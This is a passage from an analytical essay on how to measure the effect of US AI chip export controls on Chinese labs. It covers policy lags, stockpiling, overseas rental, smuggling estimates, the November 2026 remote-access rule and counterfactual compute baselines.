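If the shortage does reach research, the lab runs fewer experiments, trains a smaller model or trains it later, and finally delays the release. DeepSeek's R2, the expected successor to R1, shows how hard it is to date that last step. Wccftech's *President Trump AI chip export controls have forced DeepSeek to derail* linked R2's lack of a release date to a chip shortage at Chinese cloud providers after the April 2025 restriction on the H20. That would be a delay of only months, because the shortage concerned chips for running the model. But *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) attributed a delay in training DeepSeek's next model to the company's use of Huawei chips.

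Limits on chipmaking tools take much longer to affect a lab. A factory that cannot buy new tools keeps producing with its old ones, but loses the expansion or finer process it would have had some years later. Even the last stage of production, from processor wafer to finished AI chip, takes about 16 weeks by Epoch AI's figures, and the lab must then install the chips and train a model. China has been unable to buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019, yet SMIC began making 7-nanometer chips with older machines in July 2021, and the effect of the ban became clear only around 2023. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain unable to go beyond a 5-nanometer-class process until at least the end of the decade.

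These are rough estimates of each delay, leaving out stockpiles:

| Step | Chips | Chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sales stop | At once, or within about a month | At once for American sellers, often six months later or never for Japanese and Dutch ones |
| Labs get fewer chips | 6 to 12 months | 3 to 4 years |
| Models suffer | Another 6 to 18 months | Another 1 to 2 years |
| Total | 1 to 2.5 years | 4 to 6 years |

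By these estimates, chip limits introduced after 2025 and tool limits introduced after 2022 would have little effect on a Chinese model released at the end of 2026.

### Buying before the deadline

Anticipation is a change in behavior before a rule takes effect, because people expect the rule. Difference-in-differences assumes that there is none. In the notation used above for staggered adoption:

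Yₜ(g) = Yₜ(0) for every t before g

Until the rule arrives at date g, in other words, a lab that will face it does what it would have done without it.

The assumption fails for the first rule. The August 2022 notice put about $400 million of Nvidia's quarterly sales at risk six weeks before the October rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). The government let Nvidia keep developing the H100 in China and handling orders through Hong Kong, but Nvidia needed a license to sell the chips to Chinese customers. A researcher who uses September 2022 as the "before" period is using a month when the restriction already applied.

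Companies widely expected the later rules and bought ahead of them. By August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips amid fears of new limits, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips, including 100,000 A800 GPUs* (2023). Chips worth $1 billion, including about 100,000 A800s, were due that year, and the other $4 billion were due in 2024. Fortune put the 2024 orders at more than $5 billion. The October rule then blocked the A800 and H800, so most of the chips ordered for stockpiles probably never arrived. But the companies had already been buying legally for a year, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that 790,000 A800s and H800s were bought before the ban. Former officials told CSIS that the administration had recognized the problem by December 2022, ten months before it acted.

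Buyers had even more warning about high-bandwidth memory. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (The Jakarta Post, 2024) reports that Huawei, Baidu and others increased their purchases from early 2024, and that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. RAND notes that reports of a planned ban emerged in July, five months before the rule. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign memory, 7 million of which Samsung shipped in the month between the rule's announcement and its full enforcement. The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, about twice as many Ascend chips as they expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

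Chinese companies also stocked up on chipmaking tools. They spent $38 billion on products and services from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Some of this spending was for ordinary expansion, since China was also building factories for older kinds of chips. But two companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought some tools they never used, under what a source described to CSIS as a "buy everything you can, while you can" strategy. They sold the unused tools to SMIC, which received them in early 2025 for its 7-nanometer factory.

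The H20 rush of early 2025 shows why orders are a poor measure of a stockpile. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, ahead of a possible ban, according to Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. But Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion of them in the quarter before the license requirement stopped sales, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for around $12 billion, or $3 billion a quarter. Orders were therefore more than five times the 2024 rate, but deliveries were only about one and a half times that rate. The extra deliveries came to about $1.6 billion, or some 130,000 chips. Not all of those were bought in anticipation of a ban, because Fortune attributes the rush to a surge in demand for DeepSeek's models.

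### How a stockpile can reverse the result

Suppose a lab owns 10,000 chips and would add 10,000 a year without the controls. Expecting a ban, it buys 20,000 just before the deadline and none afterwards. The table compares its stock with what it would have had. The last two columns assume that chips sold after the first year are three times as fast, roughly the speedup from the A100 to the H100. They count each of these faster chips as three of the older ones.

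| Years after the deadline | With controls | Without controls | Difference | Without controls, faster chips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 10,000 | +20,000 | 10,000 | +20,000 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 20,000 | +10,000 | 20,000 | +10,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 50,000 | −20,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 40,000 | −10,000 | 80,000 | −50,000 |

If chip speeds stay the same, a study that measures the effect after one year finds that the controls increased the lab's compute, while one that measures it after three years finds that they reduced it. The effects in years one, two and three average exactly zero.

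Faster chips make the lab fall behind sooner, after 16 months instead of 24. After three years, it has 38 percent of the compute it would have had, instead of 75 percent. The example assumes that the lab could afford as many of the new chips as of the old. If the new chips cost twice as much and the lab's budget stayed the same, it would buy half as many and fall behind after 20 months.

The effect on the lab's models comes later still. If each model reflects the chips its lab had a year before, the lab's models remain better than they would have been without the controls for three years in the simple case, and for 28 months if chips get faster at the same price. This early gain is part of the policy effect, but it is a misleading guide to what the controls do in the long run. A researcher estimating the compute effect can avoid the problem by using the number of chips the lab actually had,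 if that number is available, instead of the date of the rule.

A stockpile also biases the estimate if the researcher takes the "before" measurement too late. Suppose an American lab is a perfect comparison and grows from 10,000 chips at the deadline to 40,000 three years later. The Chinese lab has 30,000 chips on the eve of the deadline and still has 30,000 three years later. Difference-in-differences using these counts gives 0 − 30,000 = −30,000, three times the true loss. Counting before the extra purchase would give the correct −10,000.

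There is hardly any period free of stockpiling in which to take that earlier count. Chinese companies were stocking up for the second chip rule by August 2023, ten months after the first, and had started buying extra memory by early 2024. A count from before August 2022 avoids most of the stockpiling, but the estimate then combines the effects of all the rules and leaves out labs founded in 2023.

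### The "not yet" argument

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, critics such as Brookings argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. Supporters replied that the controls had not yet had time to work. Heim and Huang wrote that the real restrictions began in October 2023, that China was still running data centers from before then, and that the real test would come when those needed upgrading or expansion. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the controls "have not yet had an opportunity to fully bite", and in March CSIS wrote that their greatest potential effects were well in the future.

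Supporters of the controls had a good case on timing. R1 came out 14 months after the October 2023 rule took effect, near the short end of the one to two and a half years that a chip limit takes to have an effect, even without stockpiles. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on H800s, which were legal to buy until that rule, and Nvidia's next generation of chips was only beginning to reach American customers. A strong Chinese model was therefore likely at that date whether or not the controls would matter later, so R1 was little evidence for either side.

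Unless supporters of the controls say how long the delay should last, they can explain any result. They can say the controls need more time if Chinese labs do well, and that the controls have worked if the labs do badly. Each new rule also gives them a reason to restart the count. By 2026 some supporters no longer relied on the delay. Anthropic, an American lab that competes with the Chinese ones, called the controls "incredibly successful" and attributed how close Chinese models were to American ones to talent, loopholes and distillation. All three may have contributed, but without an estimate of how much each did, a supporter could use them to explain away almost any level of Chinese performance.

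A testable version of the argument would include a quantity, a date, a size and the policy assumed. For example, a supporter could have predicted in January 2025 that if the chip limits stayed in force, the best Chinese model at the end of 2026 would trail the best American one by at least 15 months on a given test. A lag of nine months would have counted against the argument. Supporters' predictions were looser. CSIS, for instance, thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two even under extremely aggressive controls, a prediction that could hold even if the controls had no effect.

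Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to a testable claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips and guessed that the major American companies had at most two to three times as many. He expected the gap to "grow greatly" on the next generation of clusters because of the controls. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output for the year will equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. But Chinese labs also use other chips, and Epoch AI's weak guess in *Keeping up with the GPTs* was that the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute had stayed about the same.

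Amodei also wrote that the question for 2026 and 2027 was whether China could get "millions of chips". Huawei alone should make about 1.5 million in 2026, but they average only about 60 percent of an H100's computing power, so the answer depends on which chips he meant.

The capability lag shows no sign of a large change either. Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In 2026, Ahmed estimated a lag of up to nine months. The two estimates may rest on different methods, so the lag could have grown somewhat, but a dramatic increase should have been visible. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that China's one near-frontier company would need chips at a much larger scale to stay there. Chinese labs did stay within months of the frontier, so they either obtained the extra compute or needed less of it than he thought.

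CSIS reported in March 2025 that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of the year. In September, Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that its capacity for 7-nanometer and finer chips would reach 45,000 wafers a month by then. Both figures are projections, but they suggest that SMIC's stockpiled tools were still supporting its expansion three years after the October 2022 limits.

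The most precise forecast concerned memory. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would run short of foreign memory by the end of 2025 and, without smuggling, would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than the 805,000 they expected for 2025. Chinese memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is far higher:

| Memory used | Ascend chips in 2026 |
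|---|---|
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 510,000 |
| Slower memory that is easier to get | 750,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

The forecast was nearly right about Chinese high-bandwidth memory but wrong about total chip output, mainly because Huawei designed a chip around slower memory. Even without the chips that used stockpiled or smuggled memory, output would have risen to 990,000. The forecast was more accurate about compute. The new chips have about half the H100's arithmetic speed, while Epoch AI's totals imply that the 910C has about 80 percent. At those speeds, the 990,000 chips would provide slightly less compute than the roughly 650,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025.

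The policy also changed before most of these predictions came due. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, which should have brought the predicted damage sooner, then moved to allow sales of the H200 in January 2026. Amodei called the second decision "crazy" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Supporters can fairly reply that they were predicting the effects of controls that stayed in place, but the reply is weaker because not many H200s have arrived.

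It is too early to judge two of the predictions. The Foundation for American Innovation predicted that the turning point in AI capability would likely come between 2025 and 2027. CSIS argued that China could match the largest American clusters in the near term by pooling its chips, but that it could no longer do so when a single leading model needed millions of chips, which CSIS expected by 2030. Testing either prediction will require counting the compute that Chinese labs can use, including chips that never appear in Nvidia's sales to China.

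## Compute the rules did not reach: data centers abroad and smuggled chips

Nvidia's reported sales to China leave out two large supplies of compute. Chinese companies legally rent advanced chips in data centers abroad, and smugglers bring others into China. Published estimates put each at around a third of Chinese companies' compute, although these are shares of different totals. A researcher who assumes that Chinese labs lost everything the rules stopped them from buying will overstate the loss and therefore understate how much compute matters.

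### Assigned to a treatment, but not treated

Statisticians use the term non-compliance when some subjects assigned to a treatment do not receive it, or receive less of it than assigned. The term does not imply wrongdoing. A patient in a drug trial who forgets to take the pills is a non-complier, and so is a Chinese lab that makes up for banned chips by renting computing power, even if the rental is legal.

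The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of assignment across those who comply and those who don't. In Angrist's draft study, this was the effect of draft eligibility on earnings. He divided it by the effect of eligibility on the chance of serving.

For the chip controls, the division would be:

effect of a unit of compute = (effect of the rules on capability) / (effect of the rules on compute)

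The numerator is the policy effect and the denominator is the dose. Comparing Chinese models from before and after the rules gives at most the numerator, and only if nothing else changed. Estimating the compute effect requires counting the leaks, but estimating the policy effect does not, because the leaks are part of how the controls worked.

### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

Suppose a Malaysian company buys H100s for a data center near Kuala Lumpur, and a lab in Beijing sends it a training program over the internet. The chips never leave Malaysia, and the lab gets back only the results. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity this way, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. Both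 opinions predate the chip controls. They meant that until November 2026 a data center abroad could let a Chinese lab use chips that nobody could sell to the lab without a license.

The October 2023 rule partly closed this gap. From that November, sellers needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance could not buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia without a license. It could still rent them from a Malaysian or American owner, because the requirement depended on who received the chips, not who used them.

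For a year, some sellers were unsure whether even this requirement still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS had moved part of it to another section of the regulations when it introduced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, companies could easily conclude that the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS clarified in guidance published on May 31, 2026 that sellers still needed a license to ship to a Chinese-owned company in, for example, Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. The guidance also let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

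Any chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought abroad during that year of confusion are hard to count. Estimates of smuggling into China would miss them because they never entered China, and estimates of rented chips would miss them because Chinese companies owned them.

### How much Chinese companies rent

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). With a TPP of about 36,000 each, those chips have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s. The best Nvidia chip Tencent could then buy for use in China was the H20, which required a license, and it would have needed about 228,000 of them to get the same computing power. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

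*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research that data centers abroad supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. According to the same article, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected before the November rule that Chinese companies would be able to use about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. The increase of 1.8 million would have been about twice the computing power of all the AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

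If 1 million H100-equivalents is 30 percent of the total, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million, with 2.3 million of them in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives somewhat lower totals. One of its writers added up chip shipments, domestic production, reports of smuggling and estimated access to Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million. A colleague then estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and got 2.8 million. The second writer already knew the first result and admitted to a good deal of guessing, so the close match is limited support for either figure.

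Rented compute is the hardest part to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips from 2022 through 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available for rent. Chinese companies would have 450,000 H100-equivalents if they rented 5 percent of those, and 1.35 million if they rented 15 percent. No public record shows which is closer. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas in August 2026. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses this compute unless it can see into the cloud companies' operations, for instance by making them identify their customers.

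The Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Such a contract shows how much compute a company expects to use, but not how much of it is already running.

A chip rented abroad may also be worth less than one at home. ChinaTalk suggested that connection delays probably make overseas chips unsuitable for large training runs. A reader replied that distance hardly matters for training, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader's argument is stronger, because during training the chips exchange results mainly with one another inside the data center, and the lab in China only has to send instructions and collect the model. Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models this way. But a lab that cannot send its users' data abroad may be unable to train on that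 data there, or to serve Chinese users from there, so 30 rented units may replace fewer than 30 units at home.

### Smuggled chips as a measurement problem

Every estimate of chip smuggling starts from discovered cases, because smugglers do not report their sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative journalism to collect evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimates with 90 percent confidence that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate is 660,000, so there is no direct evidence for more than half of those chips.

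An earlier estimate covers only 2024. In a working paper released by the think tank CNAS (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used open-source evidence and a probabilistic model to estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips that year, with a median of about 140,000. They counted chips rather than H100-equivalents, so their figure cannot be subtracted directly from Epoch AI's total to find how much came in during other years.

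Trade statistics provide a partial check that does not rely on finding individual cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' records of the same trade often differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. At an assumed $40,000 for each H100 and its share of the server, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 H100s, only 12 percent of Epoch AI's median overall estimate.

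In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 roughly 2, including the rest of the server and the cooling. Assuming the 1.5 gigawatts also includes these, it would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, and about 1.7 million if they were all B200s. Both totals are well above Epoch AI's median, but the SemiAnalysis figure dates from almost a year later.

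Changes over time are even harder to establish. The number of known cases depends on how hard prosecutors and journalists look, so a rise in indictments may reflect more investigation rather than more smuggling. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had climbed to $2.8 million by November 2026, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). That rise may reflect a smaller supply of smuggled chips or greater demand for them.

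The uncertainty is large enough to change whether smuggled chips were a minority or a majority of China's compute. Epoch AI puts the documented chips at roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that the legal and domestic supply was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up 19 percent of the total at the low end of the range, 35 percent at the median and 57 percent at the high end.

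### How the error carries into the value of compute

Suppose a lab would have had 140 units of compute without the controls, all in China. The controls halve its domestic supply to 70 units, and the lab rents another 30 abroad. A researcher who counts only the domestic supply sees a 50 percent cut, but the lab has 100 units in total, so its compute fell by 29 percent.

Now suppose the researcher knows that the controls delayed the lab's models by exactly six months. Dividing that delay by the 70 units the rules seem to have removed gives 0.086 months per unit, but the lab really lost only 40 units, so the correct figure is 0.15 months per unit, which is 75 percent higher.

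The error is larger if delay depends on how many times compute halves, as in the earlier example. A fall from 140 to 100 is log₂(140/100) = 0.49 halvings. The last row of the table adds 20 smuggled units.

| What the researcher counts | Compute left | Apparent fall | Halvings | Delay per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic supply | 70 | 50% | 1.00 | 6 months |
| Domestic supply and rental | 100 | 29% | 0.49 | 12 months |
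| Domestic supply, rental and smuggled chips | 120 | 14% | 0.22 | 27 months |

All three rows describe the same lab with the same six-month delay. If the lab has no smuggled chips, the second row is correct, and the researcher who missed the rental has found half of the true effect. That researcher would predict a one-year delay for a lab that lost three quarters of its compute (two halvings), when the answer is about two years. Better tests of the lab's models would not reveal the mistake, because it is entirely in the denominator.

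Real estimates of smuggling leave almost as much room for error. Suppose, for illustration, that China would have had 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 without the controls, that the controls delayed its labs by six months, and that nobody rented anything abroad. The low estimate of smuggling puts China's actual total at about 1.5 million, which implies a delay of 4.2 months per halving of compute. The high estimate puts it at 2.8 million, which implies 11.7 months.

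Some rental would have happened without the controls, since companies also rent to serve customers abroad or to avoid building data centers. If the lab in the table would have rented 10 of its 30 units anyway, it would have had 150 units without the controls and still has 100 with them. The controls then cut its compute by 33 percent instead of 29, and each halving set the lab back about 10 months. So the researcher needs to know how much rental the rules caused, which is harder to find out than the total amount.

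In each of these cases, ignoring the extra chips makes compute look less important than it is. Good Chinese models are therefore weaker evidence that chips hardly matter, because the labs had access to more chips than the rules suggest. Counting the extra chips does not show that chips matter a great deal, and the correction is only fair if the researcher chooses a figure for smuggling, or commits to reporting results for the whole range of estimates, before looking at how well the models did.

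### Who could rent

Chinese companies' access to compute abroad was neither equal nor random. Tencent could commit $1.2 billion to a single contract, which few start-ups could do. But the companies that rent the most compute abroad are not necessarily the ones that depend on it most. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed to cope with losing overseas capacity because they invested early in data centers and hardware at home. He considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their rivals.

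This makes it risky to compare labs that rent with labs that don't. Suppose a rich lab would score 70 on some test without renting and scores 74 with it, while a poorer lab that cannot rent scores 60. The 14-point gap comes mostly from money and talent, and renting accounts for only 4 points of it. The bias could also run the other way if the labs with the fewest chips at home rent the most, because renting may then be correlated with weak models even though it improves them. The draft lottery let Angrist avoid this kind of bias, but the chip limits were not assigned to Chinese labs at random.

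Even a perfect version of the division would describe some labs better than others. Suppose a large company replaces every lost chip by renting and suffers no delay, while a start-up loses 40 units of compute and falls eight months behind. On average the two lose 20 units and four months, so the division gives 0.2 months per unit, which is the same as the start-up's own figure (8 / 40). The result doesn't show how much losing a unit of compute would delay the large company, because the controls never changed how much it had.

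### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of the rental gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It wanted to align the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Sellers now need a license to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that starts providing that much compute after it has received the chips needs a license at that point.

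"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12,000,000. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 760

Tencent's Japanese contract is about 45 times as large, but 760 H100s are still useful to a small lab. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they could perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations estimated for DeepSeek's R1 in about five months. Rental below the threshold remains legal and will be as hard for researchers to count as before.

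The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit just by splitting one connected system among several buildings.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement applies whether or not a Chinese company will use the chips, but companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. The bureau will review applications involving data centers that serve Chinese companies case by case, so the size of the cut in compute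 will depend partly on how many it approves.

The data center requirement affects Chinese companies differently because it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. ByteDance and Alibaba run such systems on a large scale, while Moonshot's business is its AI models. A count of ByteDance's rented compute may still include chips abroad that it keeps for recommendations and that are not available for training a language model.

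The rule does not give a clean date for the loss of rented compute either. Data centers that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and otherwise "face future export restrictions". Chinese companies were already warning of delays in November, but their existing rentals did not have to end that month. Other rentals had become harder to get before the rule existed. Downing reported on November 9 that Nvidia was restricting overseas rentals to Chinese customers and had set its partners a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. A study that uses November 19 as the date of the cut would therefore place it too late for some labs and up to three months too early for others.

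## What Chinese labs would otherwise have built

Even a perfect count of rented and smuggled chips would show only how much compute Chinese labs have. Measuring how much they lost also requires an estimate of how much they would have had without the controls. Researchers could base that estimate on China's own past, American labs, labs in other countries, a weighted blend of countries, or Chinese firms that relied less on Nvidia. Depending on the choice, the same data can show no loss of training compute or a loss of more than three quarters.

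### Epoch AI's study of training compute

Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere, using a snapshot of its model database from January 7, 2025. It had a date and a compute figure for 2,233 models. For 11 important ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. A model counted as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. Epoch AI then selected the models that ranked among the ten largest in their group when they came out, and kept only the language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

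It fitted a line to the logarithm of training compute and let the slope change once:

log₁₀ C = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ)

C is training compute, t is time in years and τ is the date of the break. Compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ a year before the break and 10ᵇ⁺ᵈ a year after it. Epoch AI also tried lines with no break and lines that jump upward at the break. It tested every possible break month that left at least 10 models in each segment. It compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. If two types of line scored within 2 points, it preferred the one that better predicted models left out of the fit. If those predictions were about equally good, it chose the simpler line.

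The preferred trend line for Chinese models has a break in October 2021, after which compute grows by a factor of 2.9 a year. The line for other models has no break, and their compute grows by a factor of 4.8 a year.

Epoch AI's tie-breaking rules led it to choose these lines over the best-scoring ones. In the best-scoring lines, Chinese compute jumps in April 2021 and then grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while compute elsewhere has a break in December 2019 and then grows by a factor of 4.3 a year. Epoch AI also checked the trend for only the largest model in each group at any time, and found that compute had grown since late 2021 by a factor of 3.1 a year in China and 4.2 elsewhere.

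The table shows how far Chinese training compute would fall short after three years in each case.

| What China would have done without the controls | Growth a year without controls | Actual growth a year | Shortfall after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its own pace since late 2021 | 2.9 | 2.9 | None |
| Matched the rest of the world, best-scoring lines | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 times |
| Matched the rest of the world, largest models only | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 times |
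| Matched the rest of the world, preferred lines | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.5 times |

The last figure, (4.8 / 2.9)³, implies that a Chinese lab training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would have used 4.5 × 10²⁵ without the controls. A more recent Epoch AI estimate puts growth for frontier language models at about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Compared with China's 2.9, that interval alone gives a shortfall of 2.6 to 8.9 times. No measurement of Chinese models can show which row is right, because the rows differ in what they assume about a world without controls.

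### A break one year too early

The October 2021 break came a year before the first chip rule, which suggests that something else slowed Chinese training compute. Economists often look for such early breaks. Abadie (2021) describes a test called backdating, in which the researcher pretends that a policy began earlier than it did and checks that no effect appears before the real date. Epoch AI's preferred lines would fail this test because they imply that the gap between China and the rest of the world grew by a factor of 1.7 in the year before the rule.

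The break date is uncertain, though. The data has only 49 models over seven years, so a few unusually large ones in 2021 could move it. The method also allowed only one break, so it could not show one change in 2021 and another after the controls. Suppose Chinese compute had really kept growing 4.8 times a year until the controls, then slowed just enough to reach the same level by January 2025. If the slowdown began in October 2022, growth would have had to fall to about 2.3 times a year, which is believable. The October 2023 rule was the one that cut deeply into what Chinese labs could buy, but if the slowdown began then, growth would have had to fall to about 1.3 times a year, which is close to a standstill in this field.

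Chip limits take time to weaken models, so the effect of the October 2023 rule, which mattered most, should appear between late 2024 and the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's data end in January 2025, so the study provides almost no evidence about that rule's effect, though it is fairly good evidence that the controls did not cause the whole slowdown up to then.

The US already had some restrictions in place before October 2022. In 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its Ascend AI chips. Between 2019 and 2021 it put the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers on the Entity List. Smaller budgets are a more likely cause of a slowdown in late 2021 than the loss of TSMC, which came at about the right time but probably had too little effect. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West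 on compute*, found that developers trained over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware, and they could still buy Nvidia's A100 until August 2022.

Gaps in the data could hide a real effect. Epoch AI acknowledges that its coverage may be worse for Chinese models, though it believes the problem is limited at the frontier. The controls could have widened these gaps. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, announcements of Chinese supercomputers had frequently led to US sanctions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the public ranking of the fastest machines. If labs also disclosed less about their largest training runs, the known runs would understate growth.

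The study also counts only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final runs for released models. A lab short of chips could keep its final run the same size by cutting experiments, and the study would not count the lost experiments.

### China's own past

Projecting China's earlier growth forward avoids the need to find a comparable country, but it assumes that nothing except the controls would have changed the trend. The first row of the table above doesn't really test this. Epoch AI fitted the 2.9 figure to models released up to January 2025, so it already includes any effect the controls had had by then. A proper projection would use only models released before the rule, but the preferred line leaves just one year between the break and the rule.

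Estimates of China's total AI computing power show how much a single year can matter. The totals below come from the market research firm IDC, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses them to check its own data. They are in units of 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision.

| End of year | Computing power in China | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.75 | |
| 2021 | 1.55 | 2.1 times |
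| 2022 | 2.60 | 1.7 times |
| 2023 | 4.17 | 1.6 times |
| 2024 | 7.25 | 1.7 times |

If growth had continued at its 2021 rate, China would have had 13.7 units at the end of 2024, and the actual total is 47 percent below that. At the 2022 rate, it would have had 7.3 units, and the actual total is only 1 percent below that. Neither base year is clearly better. The doubling in 2021 may have been exceptional. The 2022 figure includes the months after the August notice to Nvidia and the first rule, although chips ordered earlier were still going into data centers then.

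### The United States, Europe and Nvidia's sales

A counterfactual based on the rest of the world is mostly based on the United States, whose developers trained 18 of the 25 largest models known in March 2025. It assumes that, without the controls, Chinese training compute would have grown as fast as American compute after October 2022. Epoch AI's preferred trend lines are evidence against that assumption, because they show that growth was already slower in China the year before.

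In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire offers a benchmark based on sales instead of models. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would be about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026. At that rate, 20 to 25 percent would be 6.7 to 8.3 million H200s in one year. This estimate assumes that Chinese demand would have kept pace with the boom in American demand. The revenue share is also only a rough guide to AI compute, because Nvidia's sales in China included chips rarely used for AI.

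Europe could in principle serve as a comparison for China, since it is also outside the United States but can buy the best chips. In the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* data for March 2025, the European Union had 50,000 H100-equivalents, China 110,000 and the United States 850,000. Britain, Germany and Japan, once prominent in supercomputing, had also become marginal. These countries faced no ban on Nvidia's chips, so a region can fall far behind the United States without export controls.

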